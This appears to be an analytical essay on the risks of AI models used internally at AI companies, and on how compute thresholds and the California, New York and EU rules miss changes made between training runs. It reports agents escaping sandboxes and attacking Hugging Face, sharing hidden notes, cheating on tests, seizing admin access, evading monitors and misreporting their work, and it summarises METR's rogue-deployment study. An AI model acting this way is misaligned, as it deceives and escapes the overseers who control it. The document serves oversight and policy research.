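In an invented example, the elicitation probability is about 1 in 9 million for the riskiest query in 100 and about 1 in 160,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −16 and −12, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the logarithm is −9 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −6.75 for the riskiest in 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 should therefore produce a failure about once in 850 tries, although a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

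To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

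They also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to seek power, resist shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and might act differently with real tools.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test. For a test of 1,000 queries, the limit would be a million queries, which the company in the example would run in ten days. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas a company using a model for months will keep finding new work for it. It might help if the company followed one of their suggestions and kept measuring the highest elicitation probabilities during use to estimate how much longer it could continue at low risk.

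Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. In a separate experiment, they sent a set of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It complied with 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for a slightly different set.

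Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make testing more like real use. They took old ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within two to five times the rate that OpenAI later observed. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were usually more accurate for behaviours whose rates had changed a lot.

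Simulating internal coding work is harder, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. When Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, with access to the codebase as it was at the time, a checking model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. Simulation is still unlikely to catch very rare failures, a criticism that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also makes. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-ten-million failure.

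### Why the failure rate may change

A model's failure rate can change while its weights stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and its successor. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Changes in how a company's staff use a model could have similar effects, though the evidence is much better for some of these changes than for others.

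Harm depends on the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that nobody catches in time. If reviewers catch 95% of failures at first but only 90% once they trust the model, the number that get through doubles, even though the model fails at the same rate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff stepped in 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the drop was probably at least partly because there were fewer mistakes to correct. Among users in general, the share of sessions in which the agent could act without any approval rose from about 20% for new users to more than 40% for those with 750 sessions of experience.

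But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. Watching may work as well as approving each step for mistakes that take a while to cause damage, but it won't help if an agent deletes something important in one step.

Public evidence shows how broad AI models' permissions are, but not how they change over time. Staff at AI companies commonly let agents use the same tools and access rights they have themselves, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). A model could gain more access simply because more teams start using it or somebody connects another system to save time. To know how much this happens, we would need a company's access records for the first and sixth months of a model's use.

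Longer tasks raise the risk even if an agent's chance of failing in any given hour stays the same. Ten hours of work carry about ten times the risk of one hour, but either may be counted as one task, so a company that tracks only the number of tasks will underestimate its risk. The chance of failure per hour may also rise as a task goes on. While using a model designed for very long runs, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as the work continued.

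That model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

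Memory and reliance on a model's earlier output could also raise the rate. An agent that reads its old notes may repeat an old mistake, and one that builds on faulty code may spread the fault. Few studies seem to have measured either effect systematically in ordinary company work, and the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from a test that went badly wrong.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that the attack arose during these tests and that an internal research model, which it never intended to release, was behind most of it. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

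The agents were trying to find the answers to their test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so harder tasks and longer reasoning both seem to have raised the rate of misbehaviour.

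The agents could discuss the tasks because earlier agents had left notes. In May, agents in training runs had started leaving messages in a shared internal service, where other agents found and answered them. By July they were exchanging tools, results and means of access, so an agent starting a new task could pick up where another had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a related case in which another internal model found means of access that earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain administrator rights.

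OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at the company. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test, and they spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

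When agents cooperate on this scale, their failures can no longer be assumed to be independent. If 1,200 isolated agents each have a one-in-1,200 chance of finding a way out, on average one of them will. If that agent can leave instructions for the rest, all 1,200 may follow. The notes may also have had a lasting effect on the model. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board was available, and the rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs.

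A hacking test isn't typical internal use, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in this one to measure the models' full ability. In a test it built afterwards, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But a company that then gives the model a hundred times as many tasks can expect about as many attacks as before.

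### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published two months before the attack, was the first outside study of whether agents inside several AI companies could escape their developers' control. It covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR based it on access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and on private information about how staff used and monitored them.

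METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keep running without any human knowing or agreeing. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software too much like a person, but METR's definition applies whatever caused the agents to set up the group. The investigators organised their evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

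The models could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategy. A METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

As evidence of motive, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power. An agent trying only to finish its task might still start a small rogue deployment,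 because more computing power would help.

To judge opportunity, METR looked at what would stop an agent that tried to misbehave. The companies' monitoring caught many real cases of bad behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled. David Rein, the researcher who wrote the attack plans, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and got past some of the monitoring with modest effort. Monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

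METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

Longer use also gives monitors more chances to catch a rogue agent. Rein thought Anthropic would catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because doing anything important would take many steps. If monitors have a 2% chance of noticing each step, the chance that they miss all 200 steps of a long plan is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. These repeated chances offer much less protection against a single harmful act, or against agents that have learned which steps the monitors miss.

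METR acknowledged the study's weaknesses. Companies could withdraw without an announcement, so we can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. They could also remove private information, and METR mentioned removals only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, METR avoided obvious comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant. Only Anthropic had a researcher like Rein testing its defences from the inside.

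The companies could not block the study, so it is more independent than some later work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. But the larger study covers only one month, so it shows roughly how risky internal use was in early 2026, but not whether any model had become riskier since its first week.

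### Finding and fixing faults

Long use also gives a company time to find a model's faults. Suppose a model has 20 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, a company that fixes nothing can expect 1,800 failures in 90 days. If it notices every fault the first time it appears and fixes it permanently, it will see at most 20 failures, almost all in the first week. The risk per task then falls quickly, so the model is safer in its third month than when it was new.

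OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this argument. Staff found problems that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at each job as a whole and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

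Starting with a month of small-scale, closely watched use can therefore make the following months safer. This approach works best for common, mild faults. A one-in-ten-million fault has a 41% chance of staying hidden for 90 days at this volume, and if it is catastrophic, the company discovers it only when it causes a catastrophe.

The company also has to recognise what it is seeing. In late May, before the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty traced it to the hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, other staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave one another notes.

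Some faults persist after a company knows about them. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still happening in GPT-5.4. It does little harm, and OpenAI may have had more urgent things to fix. The tendency to cheat on hard tasks is more worrying, because training can reward it whenever the cheating works. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing its model and describing what had happened. But he did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer for models that keep trying to escape their restrictions and are getting better at it.

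New uses can also bring new faults. If a company connects the model to its payment system in the fourth month, it can learn very little about how the model will handle money from the nine million tasks completed by then. The company would have to restart its count of fault-free tasks for payment work, while the model continued its other work.

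## How much a training-compute threshold misses

Better scaffolds, longer runs, heavier use and faster research all change what a company's models can do or how much harm they can cause, but they add little or nothing to any model's training compute. Under a rule based on training compute, a model below the threshold can therefore perform as well as the models legislators meant to cover. A model above the threshold can also change for months without anyone having to assess it again. And research done with existing models can reduce the training compute needed for a dangerous model, so that a later one, perhaps at another company, stays below the threshold.

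A lower threshold would cover more of the small models that perform well. It would change nothing for models already above the current threshold, and if the compute needed to train a capable model keeps falling, the new threshold will go out of date as the old one did.

### Strong models below the line

Because reasoning training has a compute-equivalent gain of about ten, it can produce a very strong model that stays below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This happened with OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and assumes that the reasoning model o1 added between 1% and 30% to that, so by these figures o1 used at most 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the total was between 1 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

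*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o1 scored 2.28. California's threshold, which wasn't yet law, would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the higher-scoring o1. The benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, where o1 did best, so GPT-4.5 may well have been better at other things.

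According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 FLOP at roughly five times GPT-4's training compute, which would mean that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and most of the best models of that period used less than about 6 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly outperform those models.

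How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most capable models, an enhancement that every company adopts matters little, because it doesn't much change which models those are. But if regulators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, a small model that has it is dangerous even if many larger models are more capable.

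### Covered models that nobody has to reassess

A model that finished training at 3 × 10^26 FLOP has no further compute threshold to cross. If scaffolds and reinforcement learning then improve it as much as five times the training compute would have, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but its counted training compute hardly changes.

Adding higher thresholds wouldn't help much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 proposal with several tiers, under which developers would register smaller models and need a permit to train larger ones. If the upper tier started at 10^27, the model in this example would perform like one in that tier, even though its training compute would be far below the threshold.

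Somebody therefore has to notice the change and test the model again. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research suggest that this is hard even for a company that tries. That threshold at least depends on something that can change during use. Anthropic could not have detected such a change by recalculating its models' training compute.

### Cheaper training

Efficiency research affects the models that come next. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, and AI makes that progress s times as fast, then a model that takes C operations today will later take

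compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^(s × t)

With a threefold gain each year and no speed-up, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. If progress runs 2.5 times as fast, the company gets two and a half years of improvement in one, so the requirement falls by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, to about 6 × 10^24. This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A speed-up of 2.5 is in the middle of the range Cotra derived for research methods from METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

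The threefold figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

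Ho and colleagues used a different method and got a higher estimate, about sixfold a year. They used families of models that share one training recipe to measure how much capability rises with training compute alone. Then they measured how much the leading models had improved each year beyond what their extra compute would explain, and converted the difference into compute. But they had only three usable families, all from Meta, and the estimate was fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1.

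Anson Ho's latest estimate, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, is about tenfold a year including post-training. Ho gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and added that the guess could change from day to day. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after a year | Needed after a year at 2.5 times the pace | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
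|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (bottom of Ho's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 40 months, or 16 at the faster pace |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 25 months, or 10 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 12 months, or 5 |
| 50 times (top of Ho's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 7 months, or 3 |

Ho's best guess is that the capability reaches the EU threshold within a year even if AI doesn't speed up research at all. Internal use of AI therefore didn't create this problem, but it may cut the time regulators have from a year to about five months.

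The lower right of the table is hard to believe. Its figure of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody has shown that a year of faster research could produce a leading model's abilities with a training run that small. The faster column may also count some progress twice, because Ho's tenfold figure already includes the gains from reasoning models.

The tenfold figure is itself open to doubt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, which seemed crazy to Ho for two fairly similar designs. One explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress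 in AI* reports that most of the improvements its researchers tested helped equally at every scale and together gave less than a tenfold gain.

If that pattern holds for today's much larger models, a company that keeps its training runs small will gain less from new methods than the leaders do, and the table overstates how fast the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls below a threshold. The experiments only went up to 10^18 FLOP, though, so this is a long extrapolation.

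Ho's other explanation is better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute. Someone has to train the larger model first, so learning from stronger models helps companies catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

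The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of the company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share spent on final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

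These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently when jobs crash and chips sit idle between jobs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, it would be about 12%.

A model's training compute can be a poor measure of the compute used to develop it. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing it probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's yearly R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A regulator looking only at the two final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

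The remaining compute runs finished models, mostly for customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. These breakdowns don't show how much compute went to agents doing research inside each company, which is the figure that matters most here.

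Growth in the compute used for experiments could explain much of the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argued that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

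Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. That figure includes chips used to serve customers, so the research budget may have grown at a different rate. And if the company bought extra research chips because AI had made its staff faster, AI is still partly responsible for the resulting progress. The threshold has the same gap whether the progress came from more chips or from AI, because a training total leaves out most experiments and most of the work agents do.

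### The defence of thresholds

Supporters of thresholds mostly agree that training compute is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter", because they can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as such a filter. If a threshold only decides which models are examined more closely, the objection that a model's risk changes after training is an objection to how those models are examined.

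As a filter, a compute threshold catches the companies that most people worry about, since the leading models are trained with around 10^27 FLOP. A leading developer could use its efficiency gains to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, but it has little reason to stop there when the same gains would give it a much better model with the full amount.

Supporters can also point out that the biggest jumps in ability have come with new models, and that a year of internal research mostly improves ability when the company trains a new model. The developer then has to work out that model's training compute, so the rule applies at about the right moment. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, the leading models improve by 0.55 points a year. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 0.16 points, or between three and four months of progress at that rate. Going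 from GPT-4o to o1 added 0.51 points, or about eleven months.

But o1 weakens this defence if OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI presumes. In that case, one of the largest jumps of the period needed at most 30% more training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, o1 would have counted as the same model as GPT-4o, which had already crossed the threshold. The defence also leaves out harm during the research itself, such as agents breaking out of a test, which happens before there is a new model to count.

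Updating the threshold is the hardest part to defend. To keep catching the same capabilities as training gets ten times more efficient each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, many of them from developers the rules were not meant to cover. Yet most of the political pressure is to raise thresholds. A regulator can't do both, so it has to choose between raising the threshold to follow the largest models and lowering it to follow a fixed level of danger.

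Even a regulator willing to move quickly would have trouble knowing when to act. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect a sudden change in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

### Large and small developers

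For the largest developers, the lack of reassessment matters most. Their main models are far above both thresholds, so undercounting a model's ability by a factor of ten rarely changes whether the law covers it. They also tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models, which the law covers too. But their models change a great deal during internal use, and total training compute reflects almost none of that change.

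For smaller developers, the falling cost of training matters most. By Denain and Wu's method, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, assuming chips cost $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed. That is slightly more than the $216 million Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in the year they studied. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, costs about $22 million, which Z.ai could easily have afforded. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, so a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a year later. Reasoning training and better scaffolds can then raise the capabilities of a model still below the threshold even further beyond what its training compute suggests.

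Companies behind the leaders may improve their training efficiency faster than Ho's average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute yet. It found yearly efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times between 2023 and 2025, though its forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with a range from 2 to 200. Smaller companies learn from published papers, rumours, and the leading models' answers. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

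A leading company's internal discoveries take time to reach its competitors, and Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to slow their spread. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it takes two years to drop from 10^27 FLOP to the EU threshold, or about ten months at 2.5 times that pace. Until then, only companies that can afford very large training runs have the capability, and regulators can study it in models they already cover.

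## What laws and company policies require between training runs

Once a model passes a compute threshold, other rules determine when its developer must reassess it. California requires regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and New York will soon do the same. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a new assessment when a model has changed significantly. Companies have added their own intervals and thresholds, and Anthropic has rewritten its own several times since 2023. Nearly all of these rules let the company judge whether a change was large enough to trigger them.

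### Quarterly summaries in California and New York

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. Delaney and colleagues quote the deadline as "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", so a company can propose a different schedule.

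New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to those in California's law. The two laws differ more in how regulators learn about companies and accidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
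| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on safety risks | None in the Act |

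The summary is due even if the company has released nothing and had no accident, which makes it useful for models used only internally. But the company only has to summarise the assessments it has made. If it tested a model in January and hasn't tested it since, its April summary can describe the January results. Any duty to test again comes from the framework, which the company writes itself. Delaney and colleagues note that a company must follow its own framework, but that neither law sets a minimum standard for its contents.

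Regulators also receive summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for them to check what a company tells them. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several changes that weakened SB 53 during the legislative process, including a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

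Regulators also learn something from incident reports, which in both states must specify whether the incident involved internal use. But these reports arrive after something has gone wrong and contain little about the months of ordinary work before it. New York's register will list the covered companies but not the models they run internally.

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company. To cover models used only internally, they also require the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, how closely it ties the model into other systems, or how much it relies on the results.

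These readings can give opposite answers. A regulator who counts days might consider six weeks of occasional use by a few dozen researchers extensive, but only one who counts agent-hours would say the same of the 21-hour search by 950 Claude agents. A company can choose the reading that suits it, at least until a regulator or court objects.

Even if the phrase were clearly defined, it would call for a review only when a company decides to use a model extensively. It would not call for another review if the company later ran ten times as many agents.

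### Changes that count under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its triggers for re-evaluation are much closer to what changes during internal use. Companies that sign it agree to assess risk throughout a model's life and to evaluate the model again after certain changes in its training compute, inference compute or affordances (the tools and permissions it has).

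Signatories also write a Model Report, a detailed account of a model's risks and safeguards, for the EU's AI Office. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their earlier argument for the model's safety. The Code's examples include the model gaining access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. Signatories must also generally update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

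Suppose a company raises its agents' budget from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, that increase made the best models' time horizon about seven times longer. Raising the budget wouldn't change the model's training compute, but under the Code the company would have to consider whether its earlier safety argument still held. The argument probably wouldn't hold if it relied on the model being unable to complete long attacks.

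The company must also describe in the report how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office could therefore learn that a model was helping to build its successor, which it could not learn from compute figures.

### Whether the EU rules cover a model that stays inside

All of this depends on whether the AI Act applies to a model that the company never releases. The Act treats a general-purpose model separately from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software that makes it usable. A company that runs an AI system for its own use in the EU is "putting it into service", which brings the system under the Act. For models, however, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market, so the Act seems not to cover a model that nobody outside the company can buy or use.

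Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act can cover internally used models through Recital 97, part of its explanatory text. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that developed it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use almost always involves such a system, because engineers connect the model to tools and company data. On this reading, the Act would cover most models in serious internal use in the EU.

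But Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research assistant meets these conditions. The AI Office could reply that the company's next product depends on the code the assistant writes. That reply seems stronger if agents write most of the code, but it relies on an interpretation of a recital, and Kwon and Casper describe the boundaries as untested.

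The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this is meant for systems such as models deliberately trained to misbehave so that safety researchers can study them, and shouldn't cover a system that speeds up commercial development. The other covers research and testing before a system goes into service. They think this exemption ends when internal use begins, but a company that describes months of internal use as testing would presumably disagree.

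Delaney and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that the EU framework "arguably" addresses internal use. They note that the Code counts a signatory's own use of a model as use, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and requires protection against models that copy themselves out of the company. The Code's drafters clearly had internal use in mind, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies follow.

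Location may be a bigger obstacle than any of these definitions. The leading American developers can run an unreleased model on computers in the United States for staff there, and so put nothing into service in the EU. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only a company's general safety framework for models that remain internal, because the detailed Model Report is tied to placing a model on the market. That expectation seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97, under which an internal model could count as being on the market and need a report. The AI Office will probably learn little about an internal model unless its developer releases it or reports a serious incident.

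### Small changes that never count as material

Kwon and Casper illustrate a problem that affects both American laws and the EU Code. A company assesses a model in January. Every day in February, its engineers make small changes, such as fine-tuning the model, connecting tools to it and adjusting how staff work with it. By March the model may be able to do much more than it could in January, but the company has disclosed nothing because no single change was material under its own criteria.

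Suppose the company treats a rise of five percentage points on a set of research tasks as material, and each working day's changes add half a point. After 20 working days the model has gained ten points, twice the amount that should have prompted a disclosure, but no single day's change was large enough to require one.

The mistake is comparing each version with the one before it. If the company compared each version with the one it last assessed, the difference would reach five points after ten working days. The EU Code arguably requires this already, because its test is whether the safety argument in the existing report still holds, and that argument was about the model as it was in January. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the company sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a disclosure, so it can also choose which earlier version to compare against.

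Internal models are particularly prone to this kind of drift. Public products tend to change in numbered releases because customers want a stable version and notice when it changes. Engineers can change an internal model whenever they like, and they can split it into variants for different teams, each of which moves further from the model the company tested.

The quarterly summary should eventually cover the January version if the company has made a new assessment, but by then that version may have been out of use for weeks. More frequent summaries would shorten the delay, but they wouldn't help much if each one repeated an old test result.

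### Anthropic's intervals since 2023

Anthropic's early policies directly addressed improvements made to a model between training runs. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the interval between assessments from October 2024 was a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, up from three months. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs. Under the six-month rule, better scaffolds and more fine-tuning would prompt a new assessment even if Anthropic trained no new model.

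The 2023 version also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the model being tested and a dangerous level of ability. A model with that buffer could grow fourfold before the next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin of safety.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. This is a reasonable objection to any frequent test, because a good evaluation can take weeks and a company that has to repeat it constantly may settle for a poor one. Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

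If research speeds up, the part of the rule based on effective compute prompts tests more often, while the part based on months stays the same. In one example in Anthropic's policy, training compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take a little under four months, and the tests it prompts would come twice as often.

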